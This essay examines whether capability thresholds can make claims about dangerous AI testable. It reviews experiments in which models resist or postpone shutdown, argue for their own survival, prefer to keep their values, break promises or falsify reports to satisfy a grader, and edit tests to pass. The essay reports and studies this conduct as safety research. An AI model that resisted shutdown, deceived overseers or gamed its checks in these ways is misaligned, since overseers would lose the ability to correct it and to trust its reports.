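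These revisions concern when AIs will have certain abilities. If the Automated Coder arrives years late, the predicted dates will have been wrong, but the claims about motives could still be right. The motives of an AI as capable as Agent-4, trained in a similar way, would be much better evidence about those claims.

### Google DeepMind's levels

AI companies also name capability levels in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) included two "instrumental reasoning" levels:

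- **Level 1:** the model is good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that, without further precautions, the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.
- **Level 2:** the company can't detect or rule out this risk even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

Google DeepMind described both levels as illustrative and didn't attach any rules to them about when a risk was acceptable. The latest version it lists, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), replaces them with a single level called Stealth and Situational Awareness, which is defined almost the same way as Level 1. When a model reaches this new level, the company will periodically assess the risk and add safeguards if using the model internally would otherwise be too dangerous.

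This is an enabling level. A model could reach it and behave perfectly forever without contradicting "cannot rule out". Google DeepMind also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. The company may accept the risk from a model above the level if the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead to significant harm.

The words "cannot rule out" also make the level depend partly on what the company knows. A better test might let its researchers rule out a danger that they couldn't rule out before, even if the model hadn't changed. The company uses its own evaluations to judge how close a model is to the level, and says these assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

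None of this is a fault in a safety policy, because a company has to decide on precautions before it knows how a model will behave. But the level isn't evidence that advanced AIs will undermine human control. It also isn't a prediction of how AIs will behave, so critics can't fairly call it unfalsifiable.

### The levels compared

Every prediction of bad behaviour in the table except Arbital's depends on both how capable the AIs are and how developers train them.

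| Source | Capability | How to check it | Behaviour | Strength | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | Knows about its off-switch and plans across many subjects | Questions and varied planning tasks | Resists shutdown | Predicted | Disputable |
| Carlsmith | Excels at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands power | Comparison with experts, planning tasks and questions | Seeks power in unintended ways | Possible; predicted for some AIs with further premises | Partly |
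| Gillen and Barnett | Does original science on a large scale | Completed projects | Pursues harmful goals | Predicted by default | Arguably in mathematics |
| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* | Makes alignment research ten times faster | Timed projects with and without AI | Schemes | 15% | Not by mid-2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than any human at AI research | Comparison with researchers | Schemes against its developer | A best guess, with low confidence in the exact goals | Not by mid-2026 |
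| Google DeepMind | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight | The company's evaluations | Undermines human control | Possible | Judged model by model |

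## What naming a level commits a claimant to

Suppose someone predicts that AIs able to do a month's work will resist shutdown, and then an AI that can do a month's work stops when asked. The person can still reply that the test was unfair, that a few AIs were always going to comply, or that the developers must have trained this one to obey. Naming a level makes a threshold claim easier to test, but the claimant also has to settle some other things in advance:

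1. A measure of the level that doesn't use X. Without one, the reasoning is circular. Claimants should also choose the measure themselves. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer what Anthropic's predicted "powerful AI" would be able to do, such as automate AI research almost completely. A forecaster can always tell other people that they inferred the wrong thing.
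2. An upper bound. Otherwise each failure only shows that the threshold is higher.
3. The conditions under which X should appear. An agent above the level may have no reason or no opportunity to do X. Some conditions also make X too easy to produce. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses tests of 16 models in which a harmful act was the only way for a model to preserve its goal. Such tests may measure problem-solving more than self-preservation.
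4. A probability. Someone who says that X is "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and loses much more credibility at 95% if X doesn't happen.
5. What to expect below the level. Otherwise nothing that today's AIs do counts for or against the claim. If X turned out to be just as common below the level, the level wouldn't explain it.
6. A loss of confidence if agents pass the level without doing X. Bayes' rule requires this of anyone who has made the other commitments, but saying how large the loss will be makes it harder to explain a failure away.

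A sceptic who says "If intelligent AIs resisted shutdown, we would have seen it by now" has also named a level, that of today's best AIs. The sceptic needs a reason to expect resistance by that level, a measure showing that AIs have reached it, and evidence that those AIs had something to gain by resisting. The sceptic should also give a probability, say what to expect from more capable AIs, and become more worried if resistance does appear.

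Sceptics also have to fix what counts as X, because they can change that definition as easily as others can change the threshold. Whenever an AI carries on after someone tells it to stop, a sceptic can say that it was confused. Sometimes that is correct, and Thorstad cites a Google DeepMind team that got three leading models to stop resisting by explaining how to comply. But a sceptic who expects confusion to be the cause should say beforehand how clear an instruction has to be for ignoring it to count as X.

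### A worked prediction about shutdown

The sentence "A sufficiently intelligent agent resists shutdown" makes none of these commitments. To turn it into a prediction, one could start with METR's time horizon and set the upper bound at one working month, or about 167 hours. If the best models are now at about 40 hours and the figure doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, they will reach a month in roughly:

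log₂(167 / 40) × 3.6 months ≈ 7 months

That would be in the middle of 2027. A deadline at the end of 2028 leaves room for the trend to slow down.

Researchers can also measure resistance to shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserts a request to shut down and tests how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from an authorized operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

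Claude Fable 5 always complied with shutdown requests on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature, but it failed to comply 23% of the time when nothing showed who had sent the request. Those failures may just reflect caution. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A fair test of resistance therefore has to let the model know that the request is genuine.

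The full prediction could be:

> Among the first five models, each from a different company, to reach a time horizon of one month by the end of 2028, at least three will resist shutdown. A model resists if, in at least 10% of tests, it refuses, delays or keeps working after learning that an authorized operator wants it to stop. The tests interrupt real, unfinished work and use the models as their companies release them. No more than one in five models with horizons under a week will resist.

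None of the seven models would currently count as resisting. Biyani and colleagues made checking the signature optional in their tests, and each model checked it and then carried on in fewer than 10% of cases.

The claimant might be 70% confident that there is a threshold at or below one month, and a sceptic 10%. Suppose they agree that the chance of at least three of the five models resisting is 90% if there is such a threshold, and 10% if there isn't. The claimant should then give the prediction a 66% chance of coming true, and the sceptic 18%. Bayes' rule determines how confident each should be in the threshold after seeing the result.

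| | Before the tests | If at least three resist | If fewer than three resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 50% | 1% |

Most models might already resist shutdown at horizons of under a week. The sceptic would then have to admit that ordinary commercial models resist shutdown under fair conditions. The claimant would have to admit that the claim was wrong about weaker models and that something other than intelligence may be responsible. The upper bound could still be right, but only if models kept resisting as they improved. At present, the three models with downloadable weights, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, have the highest average rates of non-compliance. The other four failed to comply at most 1.1% of the time on either benchmark, although differences in the companies' training methods could explain this.

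If resistance appears on time, the sceptic has to raise their credence from 10% to 50% and stop calling the claim unfalsifiable, but doesn't have to accept that AI will cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe depends on agents resisting shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would itself interfere with many goals. Continuing a programming task is also much less serious than sabotaging an off-switch.

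If resistance doesn't appear at all, the claimant has to lower their probability from 70% to 21% and can't say that the models weren't intelligent enough. The claimant may propose a higher threshold, but this is a new claim that needs its own upper bound, and people have less reason to believe it than the first one. The sceptic still can't conclude that no AI will ever resist. If fewer than five models reach a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, neither side has to concede anything about resistance.

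### Escape clauses

The prediction is about models "as their companies release them", so the claimant can't blame training if it fails. Many threshold claims allow this excuse. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) repeats that AIs will act on their drives "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and others add "unless trained otherwise".

Philosophers have studied similar qualifications in *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold "other things being equal". In economics, for example, when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price goes up. This has exceptions, such as when a government fixes the price. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) quotes the philosopher Marc Lange, who described the resulting problem as a dilemma. The law is false without the qualification, but with it the law seems to mean only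 that the price goes up unless it doesn't, which is empty. *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) argues that adding "ceteris paribus" can make a perfectly good claim untestable.

A clause that lists its exceptions avoids the dilemma. "AIs at this level resist shutdown unless their developers rewarded them for complying" can be tested on any AI that never got such a reward. Lange (2002) argues that even an open-ended clause can be meaningful. His example is that nobody but an aristocrat became an officer in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, showed exceptional gallantry "or something like that". People understand what else would count as an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) contrasts this with another of Lange's examples, a woman who says she can run a four-minute mile.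 Each time she fails, she adds an exception, such as "except on this track", and it soon becomes clear that she hasn't committed herself to anything.

The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Whoever uses the clause promises to explain every exception by something people can detect independently of that exception. If a price stays the same when demand rises, an economist can point to a law that fixes the price, but can't just infer from the unchanged price that something must have interfered.

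Their condition seems necessary but not sufficient. Earman and Roberts consider the absurd law "Ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity." A wooden ball doesn't conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains why, and chemists can examine that structure independently. One could similarly say that AIs with four-letter names resist shutdown, and explain each exception by details of that AI's training. So a claimant also has to show that intelligence makes a difference. One way is to train a larger and a smaller model on the same data by the same method, and see whether the more capable one resists shutdown more.

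Omohundro's word "explicitly" helps because it suggests a deliberate measure that people could find, such as a reward for stopping when asked. A claimant keeps Pietroski and Rey's promise by finding such a measure in the training records, not by saying that the training must have contained one.

"Unless trained otherwise" is a worse clause. Developers train every model, and training affects everything a model does, so the clause can excuse any failed prediction. It would be better to limit it to training specifically about shutdown. The claimant could then predict that an otherwise identical model without that training would resist shutdown, and a company could test this. But even with this narrower exception, if ordinary training reliably prevents resistance, the threshold claim might be true and still give people little reason to worry.

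### Repairing a claim and rescuing it

A failed prediction doesn't reveal which assumption was wrong, even when there is no escape clause. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, only together with other assumptions. In the shutdown example:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃) → O

H is the threshold claim, and O is the prediction that the models will resist. A₁ is the assumption that time horizons measure the right kind of ability, A₂ that the models understood the request, and A₃ that they didn't realize they were being tested. If O is false, H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which, so the claimant can always keep H by giving up an assumption.

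This is sometimes the right thing to do. In the nineteenth century, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers kept the theory and suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury didn't move as expected. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

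The philosopher Imre Lakatos noted that some theories rule out an event only if nothing else interferes, and he proposed a way to judge such repairs. He called a series of changes to a theory progressive if they lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only make the theory fit what people already know. Vulcan was a reasonable suggestion at first, since astronomers could look for it, but it became less reasonable with each unsuccessful search.

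Someone who gives up A₃ and says that the models recognized the test should expect more resistance in tests that are harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues report that outside judges found the tests based on real developers' work much harder to recognize than the others, and that four of the seven models always complied in them. So there is no sign yet that these four complied in the easier tests only because they recognized them.

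The sceptic's explanation that a model was confused is also a repair. It predicts that models will comply once they know the request is genuine. But in the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed the signature, so confusion about who sent the request can't explain them. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work.

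### Ngo's request for predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to get commitments of this kind from Yudkowsky in a written conversation in September 2021, later published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*. Yudkowsky's argument that AI is dangerous relied on highly capable minds acting roughly as expected utility maximizers. Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. He said it would be strange if people could use the theory to make such strong claims about things nobody could check yet, but not to predict anything they could check.

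Yudkowsky replied that his theory doesn't often make new predictions, because people already know most of what it implies. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Other theories of the mind don't specifically predict this, though a critic may dismiss it as common sense. Similarly, his theory predicts that if a new regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Ngo answered that people often overestimate how well a theory fits what they already know, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

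Yudkowsky thought he should still draw conclusions. He said that there were only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to reason from them rely on some other theory without admitting it. Someone lost in a forest should still try to find north, though with less confidence than if they had a map. This is a good answer to the view that only advance predictions count as evidence. But it also implies, as he acknowledged, that he should be less confident than someone with a tested theory.

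He did make one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign values to outcomes and weights to possible futures, and multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. Solving many novel problems is a rough level, but people can check it, and AIs have arguably reached it since. The qualification "by default, usually, roughly" would need to be more exact before anyone could say that the prediction had failed.

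In a later conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 what AIs would be able to do before they reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't recall a particular prediction, and said that on his view he shouldn't expect to know this. He also had a reason not to be specific about how general intelligence works. If his ideas were right, publishing them could help people build it, and if they were wrong, they wouldn't support his argument. That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but other people can't check his ideas without them.

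The two then looked for a test on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky suspected that AIs without much general intelligence would be worse at science than even people of low ability, which Ngo considered a strong prediction. But Yudkowsky had little faith in peer review, so he didn't think that writing papers that passed it would show scientific ability. Ngo observed that this made it harder to find a test.

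One reader of the first conversation used the same theory to make a prediction that biologists could check. A bacterium shouldn't waste energy by turning one substance into another and back again. If one seemed to, the reader would expect biologists to find a benefit they had missed. If they found none, the reader would count that heavily against the theory. This repair, which the reader announced before anyone needed it, is legitimate by Lakatos's standard.

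### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on a test. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. In 2022 Christiano set out the terms, with credibility as the stake, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

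If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the result twice the probability that Christiano did (0.16 / 0.08 = 2). Someone who had trusted them equally could then trust Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would have given that result only about 1.1 times the probability that Yudkowsky did (0.92 / 0.84). Christiano added that it would be reasonable to adjust by less, because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

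He also said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. He would make no such change for a silver or bronze medal. Separately, he gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both achieved gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad (IMO) problems. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google officially entered. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI tested its model on the same problems, with the human time limits and without tools or internet access. Even these terms had left some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, which Christiano had to address in a comment on the prediction market *Will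 an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

So Yudkowsky won, but the result was less informative than it sounds. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that both systems had solved the same five problems, none of them harder than problems AIs could already solve. Neither system solved the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. In a year with more problems of intermediate difficulty, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had expected this kind of luck to matter, and since neither system solved the hardest problem, the contest gave him no reason to regret his 4% estimate for it.

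The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky tested two forecasts of how quickly AI would improve at one kind of mathematics. It didn't test a threshold claim, because neither had said that an AI able to win gold would resist shutdown or seek power. Christiano wrote beforehand that the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether AI progress is gradual. Yudkowsky also risked very little, because he gave a probability of only 16%. They had looked for a bet on something he considered very unlikely, so that he could risk more, but couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

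### Reasons not to name a level

People can often give a limit for a threshold even when an exact number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. When Ngo asked for the probability that what Yudkowsky called a miracle would save humanity, Yudkowsky said he didn't find numbers especially helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one. But when Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, he answered "Less." Someone who can't say whether resistance should appear by the time AIs do a year's work alone shouldn't be very confident that it will appear.

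Another objection is that there may be several routes to X. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that defend the AI's continued existence. In one of these answers, the AI is asked whether it is alive and says that it isn't biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work. These models also argued for their own survival in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. This self-preservation comes from the training examples and doesn't require a more intelligent model. A level based on planning ability couldn't be used to predict it, and seeing it in a weak model wouldn't confirm a claim about planning. The claimant can specify the route, but the prediction then covers only part of the danger.

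The most serious objection is that people might wait for the level before they prepare. Arbital's entry on advanced agents gave this as a reason not to treat its capabilities as an alarm. One solution is to name two levels, one at which X should appear and a lower one at which precautions should start. Suppose resistance is due at a time horizon of one month, and developers need a year to build safeguards against it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in that year:

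2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

Work on the safeguards should therefore start when the best models have a horizon of about 17 hours, which they have already passed.

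## Experiments on capability and goal-directed behaviour

Two of the best-known studies of whether more intelligent agents are more coherent seem to disagree. One found that more capable language models have more consistent preferences. The other found that on the hardest questions, larger models' mistakes are no more consistent than smaller models', and possibly less.

### Choosing between outcomes

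Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The states came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer with just "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, and in both orders because a model might favour whichever option comes first.

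They then picked sets of three outcomes at random and looked for cycles, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that answered by tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those scores don't depend on what a model prefers, so comparing capability with the rate of cycles isn't circular.

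They also looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability, using the standard bell curve. If the parrot's average utility is one point higher than the other outcome's, and both have a spread of 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot about 76% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

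The models could have failed this test, because each outcome has to keep the same utility in every comparison. The smaller models often did worse. The result is therefore stronger than the trivial claim that every agent maximizes some utility function, which is true if the function can depend on anything.

The larger models also did better on two harder tests. The value they gave a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

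One objection is that a consistent ranking doesn't require a goal. If a program always chose whichever description came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would predict them perfectly. A language model might similarly rank outcomes by how pleasant people usually make them sound. The question about the painting is some evidence against this, because the model had to come up with an answer itself, but it was still only saying what it would do. A stronger test would be to give the model tools and see whether it used them to bring about the outcomes it ranked highest.

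The method also can't detect the gaps in preferences that Thornley described, because the model has to answer "A" or "B". If its answers split evenly, it might be indifferent, might have a gap, or might always choose the first option. Adding a dollar to one of the options, as in Thornley's example, would help tell these apart. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, and treated this as a sign of more complete preferences. But a model that has to choose can be decisive without really preferring either option.

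The answers may also depend on the form of the question. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked outright. They treat the calculated values as the real ones, but a critic could attribute them to an odd question. To settle this, researchers would need to test whether the calculated values or the model's own statements better predict what it does on tasks that affect people in both countries.

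It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from capability. More capable models agreed more with each other about which outcomes were better, and the researchers suspect that this is because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, part of the consistency may come from the people who wrote that text, and a very capable agent trained differently might not share it.

### How models make mistakes

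In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AIs will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. They split a model's errors into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has bias, and one that shows a different weight each time you step on it has variance.

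Error = Bias² + Variance

They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 100% if the mistakes are all inconsistent.

For example, suppose three models each write a program many times, and four automatic tests check each attempt. An attempt scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails.

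| Model | Tests passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two always, the other two never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | Each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | Each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Model B's average score on each test is 0.5, which is 0.5 below a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.25. Each individual score is also 0.5 away from the average, so its variance is 0.25 too. A and B fail equally often, but only B's failures are unpredictable. C makes far fewer mistakes than either, but it has the highest error-incoherence because almost all of its mistakes are inconsistent.

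Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar calculation based on the probability that the model gives each answer. These questions came from MMLU, GPQA (which tests scientific reasoning) and a set about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model.

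In every model, errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. This could be because those questions were harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were much less consistent with each other than shorter ones were, although they were about equally accurate.

But longer reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, because it reduces variance without affecting bias. If model B's programs could be averaged in groups of five, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and its error-incoherence from 50% to 17%. An AI that acts in the real world often can't do this, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be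 repeated and averaged.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest ones, the trend was noisy, and error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose. The larger models were still more accurate on those questions, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

The researchers found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small language models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. The models apparently learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AIs by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The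 second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group considered more intelligent, though these rankings measure people's impressions rather than how the AIs behave.

### Whether this measures the pursuit of goals

Error-incoherence can rise just because a model is improving. Suppose a small model always fails a test and a larger one passes it half the time. The small model's error-incoherence is 0% and the larger one's is 50%, but that doesn't show the larger one is worse at pursuing the goal of passing. A similar effect may explain why error-incoherence sometimes rose with size on the hardest questions. It doesn't explain the result about longer reasoning on the same question, since the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

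The opposite problem can arise on easy questions. If the answer key is wrong, a good model will give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining errors, which then look more consistent. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no errors.

More fundamentally, the consistency of a model's mistakes doesn't reliably show whether it has a goal. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will keep giving the same wrong answer without wanting anything. An AI that secretly wanted a project to fail might break a different part of the program each time so that nobody noticed a pattern. Its error-incoherence would be high even though it was pursuing a single goal. To detect that goal, researchers would need to measure whether different actions led to the same result, which is close to what Soares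 meant by wanting.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe that what developers rewarded was close to what developers intended. They say that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting errors may come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what it was rewarded for. So their results give little reassurance about badly designed rewards, and they argue for more research on that problem.

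### Why the two studies are compatible

Mazeika and colleagues measure whether an agent ranks outcomes consistently, while Hägele and colleagues measure whether its failures are consistent. The same agent can therefore be coherent on the first measure and incoherent on the second, without either finding being wrong. For example, a weak chess player who always prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, but loses in a different way each time, would have perfectly coherent preferences and make very incoherent errors.

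The methods also differ in how they use repeated answers to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues combined them to estimate a model's preferences, while Hägele and colleagues studied how they varied. In the first study, the model had to answer with a single letter, while the second included tasks in which a small early mistake could affect everything that followed. A model could therefore have very stable preferences and still be unreliable at bringing about the outcomes it prefers.

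So "more intelligent agents are more coherent" is true of current language models if it means that they rank outcomes more consistently. If it means that their remaining mistakes are more consistent, it is true on easy questions and doubtful on hard ones. Someone who uses coherence to argue that advanced AI is dangerous probably needs a third claim, that more intelligent agents keep steering towards the same result for a long time and despite obstacles. Neither study tests this directly, though the results on longer reasoning are some evidence against it.

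### Shutdown resistance across models

Many people have also claimed that more intelligent agents will resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues compared thirteen leading models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model was shown a message saying that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

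This result may support the threshold claim less than it seems to, because the models had conflicting instructions. The researchers had asked them to solve the problems and hadn't said that shutting down was more important. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when a clearer prompt said to comply even if this interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

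These results suggest that training matters a great deal. The three models had roughly similar abilities, so a 70-percentage-point difference between them is hard to explain by intelligence.

Blocking the script may still require some minimum capability, since a weak model might not realize that it can. The most capable models have probably also had more training that rewarded them for finishing tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether the weaker models know how to block the script, then compare only the models that do.

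A Google DeepMind team got three leading models to stop resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply. The team got the same result by telling the models that they were being shut down so it could erase them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models were trying to survive, one would expect the opposite.

The result is still compatible with Omohundro's argument. His chess robot resists shutdown so that it can keep playing chess, not because it values its own existence. Like the parcel robot, a model that wanted the maths problems solved would have less reason to resist if a good replacement were about to take over. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that the models wanted to follow instructions and had misunderstood them. One could test this by telling a model that its replacement won't work on the problems. If the model still shuts down when asked, it probably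 cares more about the instruction than about the problems.

Thorstad adds that this was a single study of a single task, that continuing wouldn't have done any serious harm, and that most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. Resistance also hasn't obviously risen since. The seven newer models in the ShutdownMod tests rarely failed to comply, though the best of them are much more capable than o3. The two sets of tests are too different to compare directly, but if the first is evidence that resistance grows with intelligence, the second is some evidence that it doesn't.

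### Preferences about power

Mazeika and colleagues used their 500 outcomes to test whether more capable models assign higher utility to power. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and calculated how closely these scores matched each model's utilities. They separated coercive power, which depends on physical force, from other kinds.

The models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, but it was no stronger in more capable models. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, although a few still favoured it. So a simple version of the claim, that AIs want more power as they become more intelligent, fails on both measures. However, it is plausible that companies train their best models especially carefully to reject violence. If so, the results would reflect what companies taught these models to say more than how intelligence affects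 an agent's goals.

A third result fits the instrumental convergence thesis better. Bostrom expected that intelligent agents would usually want to keep their present goals, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does. The researchers gave each model descriptions of futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more capable models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist attempts to change their values.

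Some of these trends may also have a statistical cause. If a weak model's answers are mostly noise, they won't match anything closely, whether the question is about power or about changes to its values. As answers become more consistent, any existing preference becomes easier to detect, so opposition could appear to grow even if the underlying preference hadn't changed. Researchers could check this by adding random errors to a capable model's answers until they were as noisy as a weak model's, then repeating the calculation.

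### Reward-seeking during training

Models from different companies differ in both ability and training, so comparisons between them mix the effects of the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing four versions of the same model, OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. None of the four versions had undergone safety training.

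The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what people wanted or what it thought the grader would reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as company memos and news articles, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They used training because a model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or recognized it as a test.

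Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a task in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

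They also tested preferences with no moral importance, such as whether the grader or the users liked single quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader's preference more, though the trend was weak in some sets. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

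The last comparison helps answer the objection that later versions were just better at learning from the documents, because better learning alone might be expected to strengthen their response to every conflict. But this isn't conclusive, since a model that gave equal weight to users and leadership would show no preference between them however well it had learned the documents. The researchers considered several other explanations, including that later versions reason for longer and so have more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that none adequately explained the change.

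Even so, reinforcement learning also makes a model more capable, so the four versions differ in capability as well as training. Two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, provide better evidence that training is responsible. Redwood Research had trained a copy of each on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and both copies learned to edit the tests. Each copy started with the same abilities as its original and differed from it in the extra training. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

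The late version of o3 also shows why capability alone may not predict behaviour. The two copies were equally capable and had gone through the same reinforcement learning, but one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. It would therefore have been wrong to predict either that every model this capable would lie to finish a task or that none would.

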